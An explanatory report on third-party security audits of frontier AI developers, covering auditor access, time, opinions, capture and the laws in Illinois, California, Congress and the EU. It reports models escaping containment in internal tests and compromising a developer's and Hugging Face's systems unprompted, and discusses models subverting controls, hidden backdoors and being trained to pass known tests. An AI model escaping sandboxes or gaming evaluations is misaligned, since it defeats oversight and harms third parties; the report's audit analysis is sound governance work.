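# Third-party AI security audits: access, time, the auditor's opinion, and capture by the audited firm

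## What an AI security audit is and who relies on it

In an AI security audit, an outside party examines how a developer of advanced artificial intelligence protects its models, systems and data. The audit also covers how the developer contains its AI agents, which are programs built on a model that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The auditor compares its findings with a claim the developer has published, a technical standard, a law or a voluntary commitment. It then writes a report for people who cannot inspect the developer themselves.

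AI security auditing is a young practice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader audit covering both the safety and the security of the most capable AI systems, and acknowledged that nothing yet fully met their definition. They argue that publishing more information cannot replace an outside auditor, because firms have good reason to keep many of the relevant details secret (a map of where a firm keeps its models would help a thief) and outsiders can reasonably doubt a firm that checks its own work.

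AI security audits reached the news in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them in internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, proposed that AI companies take in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices or systems for a period. A few days later, Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard defines a rigorous audit.

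### An example: the claim about model weights

This report uses an invented example throughout, in which a developer announces that no single employee can copy its model weights out of its systems. Model weights are the numerical parameters set by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the filters and monitoring the developer puts around its public product.

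An auditor has to settle what nearly every word in the claim covers. "Employee" may or may not include contractors, or an AI agent working with an employee's credentials. "Single" excludes two people acting together. "Model weights" could mean only the finished flagship model, or also unreleased models and snapshots saved during training. "Out of its systems" does not rule out moving a copy to a less guarded part of the same network. If the auditor and the firm quietly choose the narrow reading each time, the auditor can truthfully confirm a much narrower claim than the one the public thinks it has read.

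### What the auditor examines

Protecting the model weights is the obvious starting point, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading developers have had AI research secrets stolen, and suspect that many more thefts never became public.

Much of the work then concerns insider access, meaning who can read, copy or alter the weights, how people gain and lose those rights, and whether anyone would notice misuse. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, group weight protection, access controls, logging and incident response under what they call the system level. They think traditional IT and security audit skills transfer well to this level, which matters because the field is short of specialists.

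A security audit should cover the containment of agents, because an agent that leaves its test environment crosses the same kind of boundary as an intruder, but from the inside. At OpenAI, agents got past the existing controls, so an auditor learns little by only confirming that a firm has such controls.

Internal use of unreleased models is easier to miss. A developer may run models in-house that the public never sees, or give its internal tools broader permissions than the public product has. Gomez and colleagues found that external checks in 2025 mostly did not cover the risks of such use before release.

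The last subject is the firm's security decisions: who may accept a risk, who may override a safeguard, and what the firm did after its last incident. In the example, the developer might require two people to approve any copying of weights but let an executive suspend that requirement when a deadline is close. An auditor who tests only the software would see the approval rule working and never learn about the exception.

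### What each party knows

Four parties have a stake in the audit, and each holds information that the others lack.

The audited firm knows where its model weights are, what has gone wrong before, and which controls its staff work around when they are in a hurry. But its knowledge of itself is incomplete. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, the tendency of close teams to keep doubts to themselves, and to commercial pressure on safety staff to sign off early.

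The auditor knows what it requested, what it received and what it tested. If it has worked for several developers, it also knows how this one compares. But it cannot judge the importance of things nobody has shown it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, raised this problem about OpenAI's embedded assessors in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not yet on the approved list.

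The regulator is the public authority that writes or enforces the rules. It can hold material that neither the firm nor the auditor would see, such as a whistleblower's statement, incident reports from competitors or intelligence about who is trying to steal models. But it often lacks technical staff. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep enough expertise to do the auditing themselves, and recommend that governments supervise private auditors instead.

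The outside reader of an audit may be a customer, an insurer, an investor or a member of the public. This reader knows its own exposure. A hospital deciding whether to build on a model, for example, knows how a failure would harm its patients, and the developer does not. But the outside reader knows less about the audit than any other party, because it usually sees only a summary or a redacted version, and the contract setting the auditor's terms is rarely public. Readers also tend to expect too much of an audit. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud while the auditor has promised far less.

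### How an audit differs from its neighbours

Several other kinds of examination produce documents that a reader could mistake for an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model, system or organisation, and "assessment" for either. An audit is an assessment that a qualified party carries out systematically, on evidence, to give others assurance.

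A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The AI industry's own guidance on outside assessment mostly concerns these evaluations. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how outsiders can confirm a developer's tests, run different ones, or contribute expertise the developer lacks. It explicitly excludes broader AI auditing.

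In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with the owner's permission. They look for unexpected ways in and often combine several small weaknesses into a serious one. An auditor may well commission such a test as part of an audit.

Certification checks a firm against a fixed, published standard. Gomez and colleagues mention ISO and SOC 2, two families of general security standards, which AI developers advertise on their websites. Internal audit is a function of the firm, even when a contractor performs it. It reports to the board and in principle has unrestricted access to internal information, which few outsiders get.

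Applied to the example, the differences are considerable:

| Examination | Who carries it out | What a favourable result means for the claim about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Outside or in-house testers | Nothing, since the tests concern the model's answers and actions |
| Penetration test | Authorised attackers | These testers, in the time they had, found no way to get the weights out |
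| Certification | An assessor working from a published standard | The firm has the controls that the standard lists, which may not bear on the claim |
| Internal audit | The firm's own function, reporting to the board | The board has grounds to believe the claim, while outsiders still have only the firm's word |
| AI security audit | An outside auditor | The auditor examined the claim and accepts it, within the access and time it had |

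These methods work best together. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest scheme it outlines for AI developers combines audits with in-person inspections, government penetration tests and whistleblower protection.

### Checklists and open-ended investigations

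In a checklist audit, the auditor works through a fixed list of questions, while in an open-ended investigation, the auditor chooses what to examine and may follow up on what it finds.

Suppose the example developer undergoes a checklist audit. The auditor checks whether the developer encrypts the files in its weight store, requires two people to approve a copy, logs every access, and has somebody read the logs. The auditor sees evidence of all four, and the firm passes.

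An auditor who is free to choose what to examine might begin by asking where else the weights are stored. She follows one model from training to release and learns that engineers test each new version on a separate group of servers, and that a script copies the full weights there. One engineer administers those servers and can read the files without anyone's approval. He also manages the network settings, so he can open an outside connection and then delete the record of it. Nobody planned this arrangement, but it makes the firm's public claim false even though every control on the checklist works as the firm described.

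A longer checklist could include a question about test servers, but only if someone thought to add it. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar fault, which they call "boundary mismatch", where a firm defends its public product well but leaves weight storage or training infrastructure comparatively exposed. An auditor who examines only the well-defended part can describe it accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company's security as a whole.

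Checklists cost less than open-ended investigations, make two auditors more likely to reach the same answer, and let a reader compare one firm with another. The results of an open-ended investigation depend heavily on who conducts it. Brundage and colleagues want a standard procedure that still lets auditors change methods and scope as problems emerge. This seems sensible, though it leaves open how auditors should divide their time between the standard steps and open-ended investigation.

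### Opinion, scope limitation and capture

The auditor's formal conclusion is called an opinion, and the usual kinds come from financial auditing. In the example, an unqualified opinion would accept the claim, a qualified opinion would accept it with an exception, perhaps for the test servers, and an adverse opinion would reject it. An auditor that could not gather enough evidence to decide issues a disclaimer, which states that it gives no opinion. Some proposals add an assurance level, which grades how much confidence the audit supports and how much the auditor took on trust.

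A scope limitation is a restriction on access, time or subject that kept the auditor from evidence it needed. The developer might put the test servers off limits, or allow four days for work that needs forty. Unless the report discloses the limitation, a reader cannot tell whether the auditor looked and found nothing or never looked.

Auditor capture occurs when an auditor's choices come to serve the audited firm instead of the people who rely on the report. It can happen without a bribe or a broken rule. A captured auditor might discover the test-server problem, accept a friendly promise to fix it next quarter, and decide that it was too minor to mention. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, join the staff for Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost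 become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." These are experienced people's expectations, not measurements. Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. That access carries a risk of capture, because the conversations most likely to lead an auditor to the test servers are also the ones that build friendships.

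### Model behaviour or company security

Most outside assessments made public in 2026 concern how models behave, and fewer concern information security, the protection of weights and other assets from theft and tampering. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, assessors mainly tested what models can do and, increasingly, tendencies such as deceiving users.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as model alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's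 own tests capture deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Some of this work, particularly on monitoring and internal use, bears on the containment of agents. The announced subjects do not include theft of weights by an insider. If the example developer hosted four such teams and all of them reported favourably, its claim about weights would still be untested. A reader who sees the word "audit" or "assessment" should therefore check first what the assessors examined.

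## The rules that govern an audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to make developers of the most capable AI models hire an outside auditor. California then passed laws on who may conduct AI audits, but developers there can still choose not to have one. A bill in Congress would create a federal duty, the European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice, and six companies have signed a White House accord that has no legal force. The Illinois and Californian laws do not guarantee auditors any set amount of time, and among them only California's AB 1405 requires auditors to report gaps in their access.

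### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a "large frontier developer" must hire an auditor every year. This is a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that first passes these thresholds after the start date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

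The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. These are, roughly, risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Two of the ten subjects the framework must cover clearly fall within a security audit. One is how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably means that the developer has not published the weights themselves, since otherwise the rule would not cover the weights of a flagship product. The other is how the developer manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

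The Act sets no minimum level of security. The developer describes its own approach, and the auditor compares the developer's conduct with that description. Suppose the example developer's framework requires two people to approve every copy from the main weight store but does not cover the test servers. An auditor could find that the developer has "substantially complied" even though one engineer could steal the weights from a test server.

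The auditor could arguably still test the public claim about weights as well as the framework, because the audit covers all of Section 10. That section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The developer might reply that it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which the Act accepts as a defence.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not define "materials". The word plainly covers documents and probably covers logs, but it does not naturally describe a conversation with an engineer or an attempt to copy a file. The developer may impose security measures on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It may restrict note-taking and copying,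 and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises.

Employees get little encouragement to tell the auditor what the documents leave out. The Act protects certain safety staff who take concerns to the state, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The auditor is not on that list, so an engineer who tells the auditor about the test servers would have to rely on other employment law for protection. The auditor also can't count on the state to know about past thefts, because developers must report unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

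The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must list the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and describe "the methodology of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed". The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

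Under the Act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But the developer picks the auditor, and the Act has no rule about auditors who used to work for the developer or hope to work there next.

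The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The list of violations includes failing to have an audit but not refusing to give the auditor a document. To punish a refusal, the Attorney General would probably have to argue that an audit without proper access is not the audit the Act requires. Even then, a $1 million penalty would be at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the duty covers.

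### Audit duties that legislators dropped

Illinois is unusual partly because other legislatures removed similar duties from their bills. *AI Audits*, a 2025 legal memo, describes how this happened in California and New York. California's SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, with the same "reasonably necessary" standard of access, until a September 2025 amendment removed the requirement. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act required an annual audit and a certificate signed by the lead auditor, but a later draft dropped both. The memo links the removals to an effort to get the bills passed more smoothly.

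In 2025, Illinois considered a different audit bill, HB 3506, which would have required the auditor to point out any part of the developer's safety protocol too vague to show whether the firm had complied. It would also have let the Attorney General see the unredacted report. SB 315 contains neither provision. An auditor can still call a framework vague, but may not have to.

### California's AB 1405 and SB 813

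Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets conditions for everyone who conducts a "covered AI audit", and SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors with proven expertise.

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 will allow only auditors on a state register to offer, sell or conduct a covered audit (CalMatters, 2026). A covered audit assesses controls, processes or systems that a firm needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of the example claim would probably count if the claim appeared in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires large developers to publish. If the auditor checked the claim only against a promise in a customer's contract, AB 1405 might not apply.

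The law gives the auditor no right of access, but it requires the auditor to describe the audit's limitations in its report, including anything in scope that it did not assess and "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". If the developer had put the test servers off limits, the auditor should have to report that refusal. The report also covers the audit's scope and objectives, the results and their basis, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the firm followed its own safety protocols. The auditor has to give the report only to the audited firm, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

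Under a special rule, licensed accountants count as meeting the report requirements if they follow their profession's standards and address the subject matter the law requires. It is unclear whether this rule requires them to describe gaps in the same terms as other auditors.

AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of any of these texts. An auditor may not take the work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, though a reasonable fee does not count. It may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are taking part. Earlier drafts also barred them from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards, but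 the final version lets them join as soon as the audit ends.

SB 813 covers a smaller group of auditors, the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that California's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework and says it takes effect on 1 January. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to operate in California. The text has no provisions on access or time.

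When it writes the criteria for IVOs, the agency must consider whether an applicant is controlled by the assessed firm or depends on it for operations or management. An IVO may accept payment at market rates, but not payment that depends on its conclusions. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending an IVO and must consider grounds that include conflicts of interest and lapses in the IVO's own cybersecurity.

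The incentive to have an audit weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. One draft gave developers with a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft only presumed that such a developer had taken reasonable care, and let the injured person prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer therefore gains something from an audit, but the provision does not address whether the auditor had enough access, so a court would have to raise that question itself.

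### The executive order and the November recommendations

Newsom then brought several of the laws' deadlines forward with Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), the agency must now publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. The briefing gives two dates for opening the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027, so auditors should check the order before relying on either. The ban on unregistered auditing still begins in 2029.

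The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to send the governor recommendations developed with national experts. The recommendations were to cover whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers and whether IVOs should verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. They were also to cover a "kill switch" that the government could verify and wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model.

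Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported in October, before the group's report was due, that the group would also advise on whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit. This question matters more for access and time, because such a standard could say how much of each an auditor needs, which the two Californian laws do not. The recommendations would still need a regulation or a new law to bind anyone.

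### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is a House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the bill would require an independent organisation to determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. OpenAI supports the third-party audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. Ted Lieu, co-chair of the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on the bill in September 2026, but it had not become law by early October.

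In Illinois, a developer can pass an audit by faithfully following a weak framework. Under the federal bill, somebody would have to judge whether the framework itself is good enough, which is a harder question. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in an opinion piece, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. They say the government would license IVOs to do this work, and they hope the licences would create a market for independent expertise and eventually give insurers something to base their prices on.

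If the federal bill passes, it could also change the audit in Illinois. SB 315 lets the state accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own requirements if that law meets certain conditions. One condition is that the federal law requires independent audits on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's. But this condition refers to audits of risk assessment and incident reporting, and does not mention the protection of model weights.

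### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to meet them. By September 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

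*AI Audits* describes Measure 7.4, under which a developer includes the available results of independent external model evaluations and security reviews in its Model Report, the file it keeps on each model, or explains why there are none. One appendix covers the model evaluators' qualifications, access, resources, and freedom from interference by the developer. Another recommends regular independent security reviews, along with attack exercises and rewards for people who report flaws.

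The Code treats security separately, so it is closer than the Accord or SB 813 to the kind of audit the example developer needs. But a developer can also explain why it had no security review, and according to the memo, neither appendix creates a legal duty to have an audit. The AI Act does require periodic outside audits of some systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that need a conformity assessment by an approved body. That requirement depends on how people use a system, so it does not apply to a developer merely because its model is very capable.

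### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity and the possibility that models break into technical systems in unintended ways, so the auditor would also examine the containment of agents.

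Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it. It does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors, or require them to report publicly. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later. If that happens, legislators will have to supply nearly all the detail an auditor would need to enforce its position against a reluctant firm.

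### The regimes compared

| Regime | Is an audit compulsory? | What access is guaranteed? | Is any time guaranteed? | What must the report contain? | What independence is required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | "All materials reasonably necessary" | No | Compliance, deviations, internal controls, staff, conflicts, methods and information reviewed | No financial interest either way, and no payment tied to results |
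| California AB 1405 | No, but covered auditors must register from 2029 | None | No | Scope, results, remedies, adherence to protocols, limitations and material gaps in access | No impairing interests, self-review or job-seeking during the audit, and a 12-month bar on certain former employees |
| California SB 813 and Order N-9-26 | No | None | No | No contents set for individual audits | Freedom from the firm's control, and no payment tied to results, as criteria for IVOs |
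| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if enacted, for the largest developers | CBS News describes no access terms | CBS News describes no time terms | A judgement on whether safety protocols are rigorous enough | An independent organisation, which Freedman and Hadfield say would need a licence |
| EU Code of Practice | No, and signatories may explain why they had no outside review | Expectations on access for model evaluators | *AI Audits* mentions resources but no number of days | External results go into the developer's Model Report, or it explains their absence | Independent, qualified evaluators and no interference |
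| White House Accord | No, the commitment is voluntary | None | No | No contents set | "Independent", without a definition |

AB 1405 is the only enacted American text here that requires an explicit statement about gaps in access, but it does not mention time. An auditor that ran out of days would have to list what it failed to assess, but would not have to give the reason. It could write that it did not examine the test servers without mentioning that the developer had allowed it four days.

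SB 315 does not require auditors to state whether their access or time was adequate. An auditor can describe the information it reviewed, as the Act requires, without mentioning what it asked for and did not get. The Act does require auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and an auditor might argue that these include financial auditors' practice of reporting scope limitations. That argument would be stronger if the Act explicitly included the practice. SB 813 and the Accord also do not require a statement on whether access or time was adequate.

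### What a firm may withhold

Suppose the example developer's auditor asks for a plan of the test network, three months of access logs, an interview with the engineer who runs the servers, and permission to try copying a harmless file out through those servers.

The Accord is the weakest of these texts. The developer can refuse all four without breaking any of its rules, then announce that an independent auditor has examined its controls and keep the report private. A misleading announcement could still get the firm into trouble under other laws, but the Accord adds nothing to them.

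SB 315 gives auditors the strongest access rights. The developer must give the auditor access to the network plan and the logs if the auditor reasonably needs them to judge compliance. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises without making copies. That is tolerable for the plan, but it could make three months of logs nearly useless, because finding one suspicious transfer among millions of entries requires software. The developer can also argue that neither the interview nor the copying test is "material", and the auditor can reply that no competent audit leaves them out. Nobody has had to settle this dispute yet, since the first audits are not due until 2028.

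A developer may also refuse anything that has no bearing on section 10. If the framework never mentions the test servers, the developer's lawyers may claim that the network plan is irrelevant to that section. I think the auditor has the better case, because the framework is supposed to cover the transfer of weights by insiders, and these servers hold full copies of the weights. But the Act has no quick procedure for settling the dispute during the audit.

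Under AB 1405, the developer could refuse all four requests, but the auditor would then have to record the material gaps. A developer may eventually commission a single audit of its Illinois and California frameworks. Illinois law would then give the auditor a right to materials, and AB 1405 would require it to report any material gaps. Because Illinois requires publication, those gaps might become public, subject to redaction. However, a firm with something to hide would have a good reason to keep the two audits separate.

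### Broad wording or a detailed list

The main argument for broad wording is that technology changes faster than statutes. The National Law Review analysis applies this to technical safeguards, and suggests that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed instructions. The same argument applies to access. An access list written before developers ran large numbers of agents internally might have included employees' accounts but left out the credentials that agents use. The wording "reasonably necessary" covers both without an amendment.

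A list can also hinder an open-ended investigation if the firm treats it as the most it has to provide. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. He objects to compulsory assessment in general, but a closed list would make it especially easy for a firm to identify the minimum.

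Under a "reasonably necessary" standard, the auditor has to explain why it needs something it may not know exists, such as the test servers. A list that required a full inventory of every place the weights are stored would solve this problem, and the developer could not claim to have misunderstood the request.

A list also helps an auditor who is reluctant to argue. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, said evaluators have told her that they "have to be careful" because they want companies to let them back in. Such an auditor will find it easier to cite a numbered item in a statute than to accuse a client of being unreasonable. Lists also simplify enforcement. If a firm withholds a named document, an Attorney General can prove the violation without calling experts to debate whether the auditor needed the document.

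In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed a different kind of standard, under which companies would give outside evaluators the same access as their own safety employees. This avoids a long list of what evaluators may access, and disputes can be settled by checking whether the firm's own safety staff can open a given log. It works less well where the firm withholds information from its safety staff, or where a security auditor needs something that only the infrastructure team can see.

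On balance, I would keep the broad wording and add a short list of items the developer must always provide. SB 315 already requires one such item, unredacted versions of published documents. I would add an inventory of weight copies, machine-searchable access logs, and interviews with system administrators. The auditor should also have to record every refused request in the report, as AB 1405 nearly requires, so that the developer cannot win a dispute over what is "reasonably necessary" by waiting for the audit to end.

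## What access the auditor needs

### The mandate

An auditor's access depends first on its mandate, the part of the contract that defines what it may investigate. Suppose the example developer asks for an opinion on "the controls protecting the primary weight store". The auditor could spend months on that store, with the developer's full cooperation, and never have the right to ask about the test servers. If the contract covers whether any single employee can copy the model weights out of the developer's systems, the test servers are in scope even though neither side has mentioned them.

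The auditor should write the questions, or at least be free to reject the firm's version. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria for success or failure. They report that developers and assessors usually negotiate each contract from scratch, and that developers have much influence over the scope of any work involving non-public information. The firm can still reasonably expect a description of the work before it gives access to its systems.

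Brundage and colleagues want to let the auditor widen the scope of the audit, but they also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down its questions and criteria before seeing any results so that it can't adjust them later to fit its findings. An auditor can pre-register and still widen the scope if it keeps the original plan on record and adds a dated note explaining each departure.

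Brundage and colleagues give auditors authority to examine any system, process or decision only at the third of their four assurance levels, which they did not consider feasible in January 2026. An audit of one narrow claim can work with less authority. In the example, the contract could let the auditor examine any system that holds a copy of the weights, or controls access to one, without asking for new permission. If the auditor found something unrelated, such as a leak of customer data, it would tell the firm, and the two would agree separately on whether to investigate.

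The auditor and the firm will still disagree about particular requests, and someone has to decide quickly. Illinois law has no fast procedure for this, so for now the contract has to set one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a clear route for escalating a dispute, followed by independent mediation. They think that if a firm refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against it (an "adverse inference").

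Some refusals are justified, since privacy law or export controls may forbid the firm to show certain data to certain people. A mediator can test such a reason by asking whether another member of the audit team could lawfully see the material. Even when a refusal is unjustified, an auditor who draws an adverse inference from it still doesn't know what the fault is. A firm might withhold its network logs because they show a theft, or because nobody kept them properly.

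### Why querying a model is not enough

Black-box access, in which the evaluator sends inputs to a model and studies the outputs, is the easiest kind for a developer to grant. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such access cannot support a rigorous audit, and most later proposals on auditors' access build on their argument.

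An auditor with only black-box access, meaning it can query the model but not inspect its internals, cannot try every possible input and has to guess which ones matter. Triggering a fault proves that it exists, but no finite set of queries can prove that there are none. Black-box tests are particularly unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw.

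Queries also don't let an evaluator study the parts of a system separately. When a system refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter placed in front of the model. The difference matters for security because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

White-box access gives the evaluator the model's weights and internal computations. The evaluator can then calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use the result to search for attacks systematically. It can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

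Their example of what access to a model's internals adds is a test for flattery, in which an evaluator wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With queries alone, the evaluator can only collect answers and look for a pattern. If the evaluator could show that the model's internal states contain no information about which kind of user is present, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not flatter users in this way.

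The evidence for white-box methods comes largely from image classifiers and open language models, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that several of the techniques were still under development. Two years later, outside evaluators had apparently not tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. There is good evidence that querying a model misses faults. It is reasonable to expect that full internal access at a leading developer would help, but nobody has tested this in public.

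Casper and colleagues also introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a developer built and deployed a system, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results. Security auditors depend on this information most, and white-box access does not include it. An evaluator with every parameter of the example developer's model could not tell from them which servers hold another copy.

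Casper and colleagues say that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, because different forms of access support very different conclusions.

### Access Levels and the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to give outside model evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about the model, and the time the evaluator gets, then combine these into three Access Levels, each matched to a standard in the Code.

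| Access Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training, with filters off on request and the model's written reasoning visible | The model's standing instructions, topics covered by or left out of the training data, safety measures, statements about internal tests | "Best practice" |
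| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities behind each output | Also how the firm ran its internal tests and configured the model's tools | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal states, and direct access to its filters | Also full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and internal rules on which employees may access systems | "More innovative" |

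Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a model with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 for a step change or a release that depends on the evaluation's result. They believe developers could offer AL2 today without much added security risk. They also warn that the Code is open to interpretation and that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with it.

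Extensive access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that some hidden faults remain very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has the complete training data.

The levels are useful for describing the dangerous-capability evaluations they were written for, but a reader could easily misapply them to a security audit. In the example, an auditor would first ask for the rules on which employees may access systems, but would receive them only at AL3. AL3 doesn't include the logs that show whether staff followed those rules, so an auditor could truthfully report AL3 access and still have no way to test the claim about weights.

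Researchers define the colour labels for access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as "grey-box", their term for a partial view of a model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor received instead of relying on a label.

### Data, code and records

Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of access, from model internals to casual conversations with employees. Each can mislead an auditor who relies on it alone.

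**Training and evaluation data.** An auditor with access to the training data can look for poisoned material, which an attacker plants to change how the model behaves. Transcripts of internal tests can show whether an agent tried to leave its test environment and how the firm responded. Neither helps much in finding out who can copy the weights. Some firms share only a statement about their tests. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once assured METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. An evaluator can't check an assurance like that without seeing the underlying results.

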